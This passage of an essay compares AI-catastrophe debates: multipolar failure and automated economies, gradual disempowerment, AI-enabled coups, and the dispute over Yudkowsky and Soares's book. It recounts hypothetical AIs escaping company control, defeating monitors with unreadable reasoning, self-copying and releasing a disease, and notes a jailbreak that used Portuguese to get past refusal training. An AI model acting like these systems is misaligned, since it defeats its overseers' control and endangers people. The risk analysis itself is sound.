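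Critch asked Christiano for a probability and gave his own. Critch saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would compete this century by giving up control and safety until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at about 3 percent at most. Both estimates had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists had started discussing the dangers and governments had started pushing for regulation.

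These numbers make Critch a structural pessimist by his own account, but they don't fully separate the two diagnoses. Shulman pointed out that a race could lead to disaster because one company releases misaligned AI to get ahead of the others. That disaster would count towards Critch's 10 percent, and reasonably good alignment would prevent it. Shulman thought such alignment would remove most of the risk, though he acknowledged that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks even with good advisers.

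In one commenter's example of what alignment might leave unsolved, each side has an AI that gives 90 percent of its weight to human values and 10 percent to controlling resources. Training has taught each AI to play its best move given what the other does, and the only stable result is a ruthless contest that makes the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter also saw two problems with the example. An AI that chose the actions people would approve of would not take part in such a contest, and AIs this bad at bargaining would probably be bad at acquiring resources too.

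In the other example, honest military AIs persuade their governments to make automatic threats of retaliation because they wrongly believe this is safe. Shulman replied that leaders were unlikely to give such complete and irreversible control to an AI that was so bad at forecasting war. The response was that they might, if they had seen it do well at other things and were in a hurry to keep up with a rival. An AI can try to do what its user wants and still be incompetent, so solving intent alignment does not guarantee good deals. Kosoy's argument works only if aligned AI becomes good at bargaining before anyone trusts it with decisions this dangerous.

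### How much would it cost to keep human values?

Critch worried that organisations that want only to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also care about things like good relationships between parents and children. Christiano agreed that they would win eventually, but his deeper objection was that he thought it would take an extremely long time. He calculated that if everyone else saves 99 percent of their income and one person saves 95 percent, that person's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

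He may have overstated the loss. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the careful saver's wealth grows about 6,900-fold, so their share of the world falls by only about a third. But the result depends heavily on how much people save. Christiano put the current world savings rate at 25 percent. On the same assumption, the wealth of someone who saved at that rate would grow only about tenfold, and their share would fall to around a thousandth of what it was. His argument therefore requires people to save most of a rapidly growing income. He thought this would be easy, because spending a small part of what they started with would give everyone a quickly rising standard of living. He added that taxes and war redistribute far more wealth than differences in saving do.

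Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried about an early period of competition. He described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that cares only about efficiency. Its automated companies make A more productive, and B lets a similar group grow so that B can keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the regulators. These groups' machines do exactly what they are told, and the people giving orders have stopped caring whether humanity survives.

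Christiano asked why the efficient group would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest to gain influence later. Critch answered that the easiest way for them to invest would be to copy the efficient group or buy a share in its companies. He added that such groups would find it easy to cooperate because they all want the same simple thing. Christiano asked for an example, and argued that if American and Chinese widget makers shared their discoveries, each would lose ground to domestic competitors who sold theirs. Those competitors would also be serving their own country's interests.

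Critch replied that two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. That explains why they might cooperate, but Christiano had asked why they would cooperate better than companies that care about people, which could make the same deal. Critch did not answer that question, and his argument that competition would remove human values depends on an answer.

### Which problem needs more researchers?

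Critch claimed that a thoughtful new researcher would do more good by working on how companies and countries can bargain and govern each other than by working on alignment. He thought technology companies would work on alignment anyway, because they want their products to obey. He said he would favour alignment work if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems follow their wishes.

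Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's story do try to align their AI, but fail. He argued for starting alignment work early because few people work on it, a field cannot grow very quickly once money arrives, and AI might advance too fast for anyone to solve the problem just in time. He also doubted that customers would demand enough alignment.

Critch thought companies would release a system once it was reliable enough to give them an advantage. Systems would have to be much more reliable than that for a world full of them to be safe. This is close to Christiano's point about customers. Critch concluded that companies need to agree on a higher standard, while Christiano concluded that researchers should make a higher standard easier to meet.

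Critch did not want alignment researchers to change jobs, and he complained that they kept taking him to say they should. Shah told Critch that he objected because many people would read a claim about priorities that Shah thought was false, though he credited Critch with persuading him that the choice mattered little.

Critch's later choice of work fits his diagnosis. In an October 2024 essay, he explained why he was working on AI for health care. He feared that automated industries would gradually stop needing people, and he wanted to build up industries whose purpose is to look after people.

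### How the argument ended

Critch and Christiano ended up closer than their opening positions suggest. Critch agreed to call the companies in his story misaligned, and regretted not saying more plainly that the story was about a failed bargain. He also agreed that better alignment methods would help, no matter when companies release their systems. He rejected the idea that cooperation itself was the problem. He described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, and said people would therefore need to be good at both cooperation and alignment.

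Christiano said this meant they broadly agreed. He granted that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining, and that people's ability to coordinate matters in almost any story of extinction. He had other worries about AI that intent alignment would not remove, but he still thought it would prevent the disaster in the Production Web. He also expected more from improving existing human institutions than from the technical research on groups of AIs that Critch recommended.

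Critch and Christiano did not settle how alignment affects when companies release a system, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of what people know about company plans. Critch said he would write another post about the confusions in the thread, and Christiano said he had thought of summarising it himself.

Critch and Christiano read the story differently mainly because they disagreed about whether AI systems that each serve their own users well would be enough to keep competition between those users from ending in disaster. Takeoff speed was not part of this disagreement. Neither tried to persuade the other by arguing that takeoff would be faster or slower than the story suggests, and Christiano mentioned the pace of AI only as a reason to start alignment work early.

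One commenter argued that takeoff speed should affect the diagnosis. A slower takeoff makes disaster from coordination failure less likely, because people would have to keep failing to coordinate for years while the danger is visible. But the commenter thought that slowness reduces the danger from a single misaligned system much more, perhaps almost to nothing. Coordination failures would then make up most of the remaining danger in a sufficiently slow takeoff. This is a reasonable defence of the common explanation, but it assumes that people with enough time will align their systems, and in Christiano's story a society has years to do so and fails.

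## Can coordination failure be the main danger in a fast takeoff?

Critch does not think the danger from competition and failed agreements depends on a slow takeoff. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he classifies takeoffs by speed and by the number of leading powers, and describes both slow and fast takeoffs with several powers. He writes that processes such as competitive pressure, which continue no matter who carries out each step, "can arise irrespective of the speed" of the agents involved. His view suggests that takeoff speed alone does not decide where people expect catastrophe to come from, since someone can worry about coordination failure without expecting a slow takeoff.

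He leaves unipolar takeoffs out of his post. If a fast takeoff usually produces a single winner, his fast-takeoff stories may be possible but rare.

### Flash wars

In Critch's "flash war", two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons. Each hopes to deter an attack by threatening to annihilate the other side and its allies. The systems retaliate automatically in one version, while in another, officials watch the screens under public orders to retaliate. A system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the resulting war kills everyone. Keeping humans in the loop doesn't prevent the war, because they have promised to retaliate just as the machines would.

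Critch accepts that this is also an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But a false alarm kills everyone only because the two countries deeply distrust each other and have no agreed way to calm a crisis.

The flash war is a convincing example of a structural catastrophe that happens fast, but it doesn't require AI to have improved quickly. The two countries could have spent twenty years building their detectors, during a takeoff that was slow by anyone's definition.

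Critch concedes that a flash war might be more likely to cause extinction than a slow war, because a slow war gives people more chances to propose peace. But he thinks a slow war could also cause extinction, for example if each side in a world war reluctantly built more and more lethal robots to hunt the other's citizens and leaders, until nobody was left. His concession fits poorly with the common explanation, because it implies that coordination failures become more dangerous as events speed up.

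### A flash economy

Critch's other fast story is a quicker version of the Production Web, his story about automated firms that people can no longer stop. On the first day, a company releases free software that can bargain in ordinary language, hoping to make its new digital currency more valuable. Developers use the software to build automated organisations that look for profitable deals, arrange them by email and keep a share of the profits. There are five of these organisations after a month and dozens after two. They buy computing power to improve their bargaining, and by day 90 many can predict how human institutions will behave. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies, selected to make those companies more willing to deal with the organisations. By day 150 the organisations have arrangements with almost every major company.

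They also have robots, mines and well-defended factories built for them. One organisation gives away solar-powered houses, and by the end of the first year it is building 100,000 a day. Homeowners who might object to falling house prices get free cars and yachts. Worried officials find it hard to organise against something so popular. Early in the second year, one organisation brokers a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, and armed drones are sent to some of the leaders to pressure them to comply.

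Three organisations then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. Even if every factory lasted only one day, a single one would lead to nearly ten million in ten days. Within months everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, but they can no longer stop it, and people die out as in the slower versions.

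The story describes a fast takeoff in the usual sense, since AI goes from writing business emails to designing industrial robots in about four months and has little effect on the economy beforehand. People don't lose control until the second year, because mines and houses take time to build. Many organisations remain competitive because they all start from the same free software. If one had kept a much better bargaining method to itself on day 90, it might have beaten all the others. Critch replies in general terms that competition favours whoever produces fastest, so self-copying factories may be more likely with many rivals than with one. He takes no position on how fast the story could happen in reality.

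It is also debatable whether the main failure is coordination. The machines coordinate well enough for the three factory builders to avoid a war by dividing the planet into three sectors, but the people fail to coordinate, partly because they have only months and partly because most of them are delighted with their houses. As in the slower versions, nobody knows the organisations' real objectives, and Christiano could again object that machines that cared about their users would not behave like this. The story shows that a structural pessimist can consistently expect a fast takeoff, but a technical pessimist can also cite it in support of their own view.

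Critch also counts races in which AI companies drop their safety standards to keep up with each other. These races could cause harm before takeoff begins, whether takeoff is fast or slow.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Other structural accounts seem to need more time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI trying to seize power. (Kulveit is the researcher who suggested that intuitions about continuity lie behind takeoff forecasts.)

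Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but more because institutions depend on people's work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy that could do without people.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of output, and pay for labour is about 60 percent. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee to earn money, and most of their customers can pay for it because they work too. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what people need.

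States need people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has given states reasons to educate citizens and extend their rights. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Even a dictator needs police, who might refuse an order. A government that taxed AI companies and had automated security forces would have much less to fear from its population.

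Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroys the people who believe in it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, an ideology could be disastrous for people and still survive.

Nobody has to intend any of this. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officials risks falling behind its rivals. Fixing one institution can also make people more dependent on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people can afford to live, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that each AI system could do what its operator asked while people as a whole lost control, and perhaps the means to feed themselves.

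The paper claims that even incremental progress would be enough, although its title suggests that this requires a slow takeoff. Faster progress would make parts of the problem worse, because regulators would fall further behind and people would have less time to develop cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness they slowly learned towards spam, online propaganda and addictive games.

But this process could not happen in a week. Companies would have to replace their staff, governments would have to find new sources of revenue, and cultural change would have to alter what people want. If a misaligned system went from human level to far beyond it in days, it could take control long before any state stopped needing taxpayers. If the system obeyed its makers, they might be able to decide everyone's future. Either way, something else would settle the outcome before institutions had time to drift.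 This is the best evidence that some structural accounts depend on gradual change, though it is society that has to change gradually.

### Fast progress, slow damage

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive hypothesis from an accumulative one. On the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms, such as misinformation, lost privacy and economic instability, weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

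Kasirzadeh illustrates the two hypotheses with a graph of the severity of harm over time, in which one line shoots up and the other climbs slowly. The graph doesn't show AI's ability, so a slow accumulation of harm does not imply a slow takeoff. Her accumulative hypothesis doesn't require AI to reach human level, and could come true without any takeoff. In Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems, ability grows slowly but the collapse is sudden. Conversely, AI might become superhuman within months and obey its users, and institutions might then take ten years to stop serving people.

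People often conflate the pace of the harm with the number of actors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI risks along several dimensions, lists gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents. Categories like these have no place for a single system that takes control slowly, so gradual catastrophes will nearly always look structural.

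Some people who worry about gradual disempowerment expect it to come after takeoff, or at least after AI has reached human level. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, David Duvenaud, who wrote the paper with Kulveit, discusses it as a problem for a world that already has AGI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls it the "Phase 2" problem in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they still have to keep control of a world in which AI is better than they are at nearly everything.

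Mowshowitz adds that "gradual" is as misleading as "slow" in "slow takeoff", because a "gradual" takeoff may last only a few years. He cites Benjamin Todd's estimate of five to ten years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He also quotes the researcher Davidad, who expected that people might irreversibly lose control in one to five years but that extinction would take ten to twenty, partly because robotics is difficult.

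Critch's more recent forecast is similar. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AGI after someone develops it, and die out as a result. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. So although Critch can describe a structural catastrophe that takes only two years, the version he considers most likely takes considerably longer. But that version begins only once AGI exists, so the route to AGI could be fast or slow.

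### Would people have time to respond?

If AI improves quickly and institutions decay slowly, people may have very capable help in repairing those institutions. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress, makes this argument against the gradual disempowerment paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He imagines millions of superintelligent AIs working on alignment while disempowerment unfolds. Each thinks more than a hundred times as fast as a person, so it would do at least 500 years' worth of thinking in five years. He expects fairly well aligned AIs to help make later ones better aligned. Badly misaligned AIs may sabotage this work, but then the main danger is their goals. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a threat if AI stays between these two cases for years, which he doubts.

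Davidson also doubts that all humans would lose power if people solved alignment. Even if nobody earned wages, he argues, some people would still own the companies and the machines, and governments could tax whatever the AIs earned. Ordinary citizens might lose their influence, but a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Like Shulman in his reply to Critch, he thinks honest AI advisers would warn this small group of the danger and its members could agree to avoid it. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

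One reply is that the people nominally in charge may have little real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he no longer decides how much it collects or how the money is spent. An AI aligned with the British state would not necessarily be aligned with its king. Another reader answered that this example looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, because Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and later kings gave up power partly to avoid the same fate.

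Davidson also tried to make the most convincing version of the argument he was criticising. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI products for customers. The AIs don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned either, and using them brings a competitive advantage. People who profit from them adopt beliefs that justify doing so, for example that AIs deserve to pursue their own projects or that nobody needs to care about what happens in 20 years. They come to prefer AIs that play down the danger. Those who still want the truth use AI less, so they control a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but it requires years for beliefs to change and AI that stays slightly misaligned throughout.

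In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) thinks both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society that slides into catastrophe almost without opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would restrain it, such as political movements against AI. People would act on what they expected to happen, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money.

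A fast takeoff would weaken this objection, since people can't build a political movement in a few weeks. But the gradual accounts still wouldn't fit a fast takeoff, because they need more than a few weeks too. Jedlička also thinks the worst disruption might come from the expectation of very powerful AI, before it exists. For instance, a country might attack a rival's AI programme because it expects the rival to win. That would be a coordination failure, and fear of a fast takeoff could cause it.

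### Using obedient AI to seize power

Davidson is more worried about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group of people uses AI to take power illegitimately. Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, and any of them may refuse. If AI could do this work and obeyed only the plotters, they would need far fewer people.

Davidson's Forethought colleagues Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that technology will probably develop very quickly even if AI cannot drive its own improvement through better software. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted in earlier work that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would be significantly superhuman within another year. That is a slow takeoff in Christiano's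 sense, but most political reforms take longer. Davidson worries about misalignment, but also about people whose AI does exactly what they want. The common explanation would instead lead us to expect people with such forecasts to fear either misaligned AI or failed coordination most.

His priorities depend partly on how fast each danger would develop. By the time a coup is visibly under way, it may be too late to resist, and powerful people will be working to make it succeed. Gradual disempowerment would give people time to study it as it developed, with help from AI. He therefore thinks coups and AI takeover need work now, while much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

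He also separates coups from a slower route to the same result. Markets and competition might leave power only with a small elite who own or control AI, without any of them having planned it. This route is structural, while a coup looks more like misuse because somebody decides to carry it out.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether replacing one person would make the harm much less likely. For coups, the result can depend on takeoff speed. Suppose that during a takeoff of a few weeks, only one person could seize power, and there is a 2 percent chance that this person tries and succeeds. Replacing them with someone who would never try removes the danger completely, so it is better described as misuse. Now suppose that takeoff lasts for years and 50 people in different companies and governments get the same opportunity, each with an independent 2 percent chance of succeeding. The chance of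 at least one successful coup is about 64 percent, and replacing one of the 50 lowers it only to about 63 percent. The danger is then mostly structural, and the important question is why so many people have the opportunity.

The numbers are invented, and coups would not be independent, since one attempt could provoke others or put everyone on guard. But the example shows how takeoff speed could affect how someone classifies a danger without changing what they fear, which in both cases is a small group of people using obedient AI to rule everyone else.

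## Does the case for technical pessimism need a fast takeoff?

Some structural accounts of catastrophe hold at any takeoff speed, but the common explanation would still be half right if technical pessimism depended on a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky's critics and defenders argued about whether it does in 2025, after he and Soares, now MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding how they work inside, so a superintelligence (the "it" in the title) would end up with goals nobody intended. Almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, which would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI worldwide and to prevent anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international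 monitoring.

### Is an intelligence explosion necessary?

*More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's Asterisk review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argued that the book hardly mentions the assumption its conclusion depends on. In the first version of the review, she identified this assumption as an intelligence explosion and called it "load-bearing for everything that follows". Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at aligning superintelligence. Collier thought this would be true only if superintelligent AI were so different from today's systems that we could learn nothing about it by studying them. If AI improves continuously, even quickly, she expects people to get more than one shot. She added that Yudkowsky had once predicted AI would pass from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, and that it had spent plenty of time in between.

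Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He went through a summary of the book's argument and asked which steps needed an intelligence explosion. He thought takeoff speed didn't affect whether the claims about unintended goals and power-seeking were true. A slow takeoff might give researchers time to learn how to choose an AI's goals, but they don't know how to do that now. That left the claim that people get only one chance, which he defended separately.

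Harms also pointed out that the book's fictional takeover deliberately avoids an intelligence explosion. A company called Galvanic has a new method that lets an AI think better the more chips it uses at once. It leaves its system, Sable, working on hard problems for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable starts thinking in ways its monitors don't recognise. Sable gets copies of itself out of the company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and releases a disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. It doesn't make itself vastly smarter until it has won, partly because it doesn't yet know how to make sure a smarter version would keep its goals.

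The book's argument also doesn't require a single dominant AI. Harms thinks Yudkowsky's default guess is that the first system to take off could seize everything, but he sees no reason why several couldn't take off together. Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have written a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed.

Collier replied in the comments that she had used the most extreme wording available and that it was inaccurate. Her revised review discusses "fast takeoff" instead. She still thinks the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. She would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die and that no current plan could work, and she can't see how they could be certain of this if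 progress is gradual. One defender of the book agreed that it doesn't justify certainty, but hoped it would at least persuade readers that superintelligence is extremely dangerous.

By then, Collier and the book's defenders were mostly arguing about how confident to be. Collier expects gradual progress and still worries that misaligned AI will take over. If she is right, technical pessimists have to expect a sudden jump to justify near-certainty, but they can think misaligned goals are the main danger without expecting one.

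### How sudden is Sable?

Collier's main evidence for a hidden discontinuity was the story itself, in which an AI called Sable becomes able to escape, and decides to, within a single night. One reader objected that earlier systems in the story had also thought about avoiding retraining, and that Sable differs from them in degree. Its new abilities come from three technical advances, which the reader thought was normal for a new generation of AI. On this view, a successful plan has to appear for the first time at some point, even in a perfectly continuous story.

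Another reader thought Collier had some details wrong but was right about the jump. Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats its monitors at the same time, which might not happen in a more continuous story. But monitors could also fail without any leap in ability. Suppose a monitor reliably understands an AI's thoughts but can't recognise sarcasm. If the AI starts being sarcastic, the monitor will misread it, because the same words now mean something different.

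Shlegeris objected in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) that a company with Galvanic's method would probably increase the number of chips step by step, if only because engineers usually work that way. He added that this probably wouldn't have saved the people in the story if the company was as careless as he expects real ones to be.

Sable wins without much self-improvement, so the story supports Harms on that point. It is weaker evidence that the argument works without any jump, because Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable one.

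Harms and Collier also disagreed about how to read *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a group of forecasters. Collier cited it as an example of a more gradual view, in which several competing AIs become more capable and more power-seeking over years and people have many chances to catch them. Harms replied that its forecasters extrapolated present trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone, so the scenario is continuous but not slow. He thought the competing AIs mattered mainly because they kept people racing. People in the scenario do have chances to stop, but they don't take them in time. Collier answered that they fail for ordinary human reasons and could have acted differently, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares write as if nobody in that position could succeed.

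### The argument that people get only one shot

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026) is a long defence of the "one shot" claim. He says that people keep mistaking it for a claim that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would win instantly, or that nobody can learn anything from weaker AI. His point is that some projects give people no second try, however much they learn beforehand.

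One of his examples is the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA had experience with earlier probes, knew the relevant physics almost exactly and had spent years planning. It lost contact with the probe three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel had leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months. NASA's experience helped it get the probe most of the way to Mars but did not prevent the failure.

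Another example is France in 1940. The French had built the Maginot Line fortifications using the lessons of the First World War, and thought German troops would need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. The Germans got through faster. Their invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing after another, but France had no time to learn from the first and rebuild its defences before the next arrived. So a gradual process can still leave people with only one try. Speed also matters, because France might have held out if the Germans had taken a month. Yudkowsky treats speed as a separate difficulty that makes a one-shot project harder.

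The argument about AI has four premises:

1. Someone will eventually build AI that could kill everyone or permanently take control if it tried.
2. If that AI is misaligned and succeeds, nobody gets to try again.
3. Until then, developers can safely experiment only on AI that could not succeed.
4. What they learn from those experiments will not be enough to align the AI that could.

It follows that people will probably fail when it matters. The third premise is hard to deny, because an experiment on an AI that could take over the world is not safe. Yudkowsky compares testing an AI while it is still too weak to take over to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by seeing what they do with ten. A clever thief would return the ten dollars, and the weak AI has the same reason to behave well.

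Takeoff speed doesn't appear in any of the first three premises. Collier questions the first two, because she doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Whether an AI could succeed depends on its opponents as well as its intelligence. She thinks there is a large range of ability in which AI would outperform human experts but couldn't overthrow everyone by itself. For example, she has spoken to biologists who doubt that an AI could design the organisms in takeover stories without many slow laboratory experiments. In a gradual takeoff, people would also have strong AI to defend themselves with.

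Yudkowsky replies that a plan for AI systems to keep each other in check still allows no second chance if it fails. He also expects superintelligent AIs to be able to make a deal with each other that excludes people. His first point is correct, but a plan that allows no second chance may still be likely to work.

### How much do weaker systems teach?

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Christiano and several other critics of Yudkowsky already accept that there is a first critical try. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, several readers agreed that developers learn something from weaker AI and concluded that the dispute was about whether they would learn enough. One pointed out that the essay's historical examples can't settle this, because they don't measure how much carries over from one AI system to the next.

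Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, described the problem as a series of rounds, one for each level of AI ability. Each round has some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and earlier work with weaker systems can lower that chance. The rounds end either in catastrophe or when people hand the problem over to AI that will deal with it properly.

Gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety, because the outcome also depends on how the risk changes from one round to the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten rounds and the first carries a 10 percent risk. If every later round is equally risky, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If people learn enough in each round to cut the next round's risk by a fifth, the chance rises to about 63 percent. If the AI becomes dangerous faster than people learn, so that the risk grows by a fifth each round,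 the chance falls to about 4 percent.

Marks listed three things that affect how useful the preparation would be: how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. The first is close to takeoff speed, the second depends on the competence of companies and governments, and the third is close to continuity. Takeoff speed therefore matters to the fourth premise, but someone who expects a slow takeoff can still accept the premise if they expect people to use the time poorly or the stronger systems to be very different from the weaker ones.

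Yudkowsky and Soares give some evidence that lessons from weaker AI may not carry over to stronger AI. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the training. The chatbots had learned to refuse in English without losing the knowledge, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect similar gaps between weaker and stronger AI. Collier replied that supervision has also worked in many cases. The chatbot example shows that safety training can fail in situations its developers didn't cover, but developers could also fix this failure once they knew about it.

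In his review of the book, Shlegeris has considerable sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's. But he says the book's conclusion that everyone will die requires one of two further assumptions. The first is that the world will still be much like today's when superintelligence arrives, perhaps because weaker AI has little effect on it or because superintelligence comes very soon. The second is that the world will have changed, with researchers who have years of experience and powerful AI to help them, but everyone will die anyway.

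An argument that uses the first assumption depends on a fast takeoff or very short timelines. Shlegeris made that argument himself about five years earlier, just before he began to change his mind about takeoff speed. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares now use the second assumption, which doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, but he objects that they barely defend it. He thinks there will be many opportunities to reduce the risk before superintelligence, and that most of the effort should go into using them.

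Shlegeris's change of mind is useful evidence about how takeoff speed affects someone's views. He became more hopeful than Yudkowsky, and prefers many smaller measures to a worldwide halt. But he now emphasises that many of the reasons for hope require every company with dangerous AI to take competent safety measures, and says it's very unclear that they will. He also thinks people might hand control to AI systems much weaker than the ones in the book. His slower forecast came with more attention to institutions, as the common explanation predicts, but he still sees the danger as misaligned AI, which he thinks might take over. He is one person, and he learned a great deal else about AI in those years that could have changed his views.

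One reader of the review thought Shlegeris was asking too much of AI assistants. The reader compared alignment research to alchemy and said Shlegeris's plan was like going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years.

### Would ten more years help?

Buck Shlegeris had discussed takeoff speed more directly earlier in 2025, in a thread under "The Problem", MIRI's summary of its case. He listed disagreements with MIRI that he considered "substantially downstream of takeoff speeds", including what to ask governments for, how to ask, and whether companies could greatly reduce the risk without much help from governments.

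The first disagreement on the list, and the most revealing, was about whether the world would still fail if it paused for ten years after reaching AGI and used the time to work out how to align superintelligence. As Shlegeris understood him, Yudkowsky would expect failure even then, while Shlegeris would not. If Shlegeris is right about Yudkowsky, takeoff speed does not easily explain this disagreement. The pause would give people more time at roughly human-level AI than most people who predict a slow takeoff expect them to have, so anyone who still expects failure must have some other reason.

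The person he was talking to thought he had misread Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky would probably still bet on humanity losing but give it noticeably better odds. Two problems would remain. The first is about people's competence: researchers would not do the work needed to keep AGI under control for that long. The second is that the AI companies were not aiming at the difficult philosophical progress that alignment requires. This is partly due to the difficulty of the subject, since ten years might be too short for that progress even with careful use of AI.

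Shlegeris's interlocutor also imagined his slower world coming true, and thought there was a more than 50 percent chance that everyone would die or that something nearly as bad would happen. The interlocutor expected this to happen for somewhat different reasons from Yudkowsky's, and gave as examples Christiano's two stories of slow failure, one about corrupted sensors and the other about people who optimise what they can measure. Accepting a slower forecast therefore changed how catastrophe was expected to happen, and perhaps how likely it was, but the cause was still AI systems that pursue the wrong things, even if competition helps to spread them.

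This may be partly because technical pessimists think the problem needs far more time than any of the forecasts allow. A third participant thought humanity could reasonably spend a thousand years on alignment while raising AI's abilities very carefully. On that timescale, the difference between a three-year takeoff and a ten-year one matters little. It should matter a great deal to technical pessimists who think the problem would take five years to solve.

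Shlegeris's interlocutor put about a 60 percent chance on alignment needing major philosophical work that takes a long time and that AI can only partly do. Even a 15 percent chance, the interlocutor argued, would make an indefinite pause "basically necessary", or at least something humanity would be badly mistaken not to do. Shlegeris objected that a pause being necessary is a different claim from it being a mistake not to pause, because people will underestimate the danger and skip many precautions worth taking. Shlegeris also argued that if 15 percent of possible futures require a very long pause, someone who can't bring one about may do more good by preparing for the other 85 percent. They disagree here about what to work on, and they could do so even if they held the same view of takeoff.

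### An inadequate civilization

Harms imagined Yudkowsky answering Collier that even with smooth progress over a decade or so, people would still die "because our civilization is too inadequate" to deal with everything that could go wrong. In the common explanation, this is the kind of claim structural pessimists make.

Yudkowsky held such views about institutions before the 2025 book. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argued that a system can keep producing bad results even when many people inside it recognise them, because those who could change it wouldn't benefit or because too many people would have to change at once. In the 2021 conversations that MIRI published, he predicted that governments would neither prepare for AI nor coordinate around it.

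The Sable story relies on the same view. Galvanic lets its AI reason in long strings of numbers, which people can't read, because this works better than reasoning in words and a company that refused to do it would fall behind. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if Galvanic's monitors had been good enough to catch Sable, another company with weaker safeguards would have gone ahead. In another variation, officials argue about whether to build a smarter AI before other countries do, and the cautious side wins. Foreign intelligence services then steal a copy, and more reckless people run it.

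Competition keeps the companies from taking any of these chances to stop. The story looks structural by the test of changing one agent, since a more careful company would only have delayed the disaster. But the race kills everyone in the book because none of the companies knows how to align a superintelligence. If they all merged and took their time, Yudkowsky would still expect them to fail with anything like present methods, while Critch's worry about competition would largely disappear.

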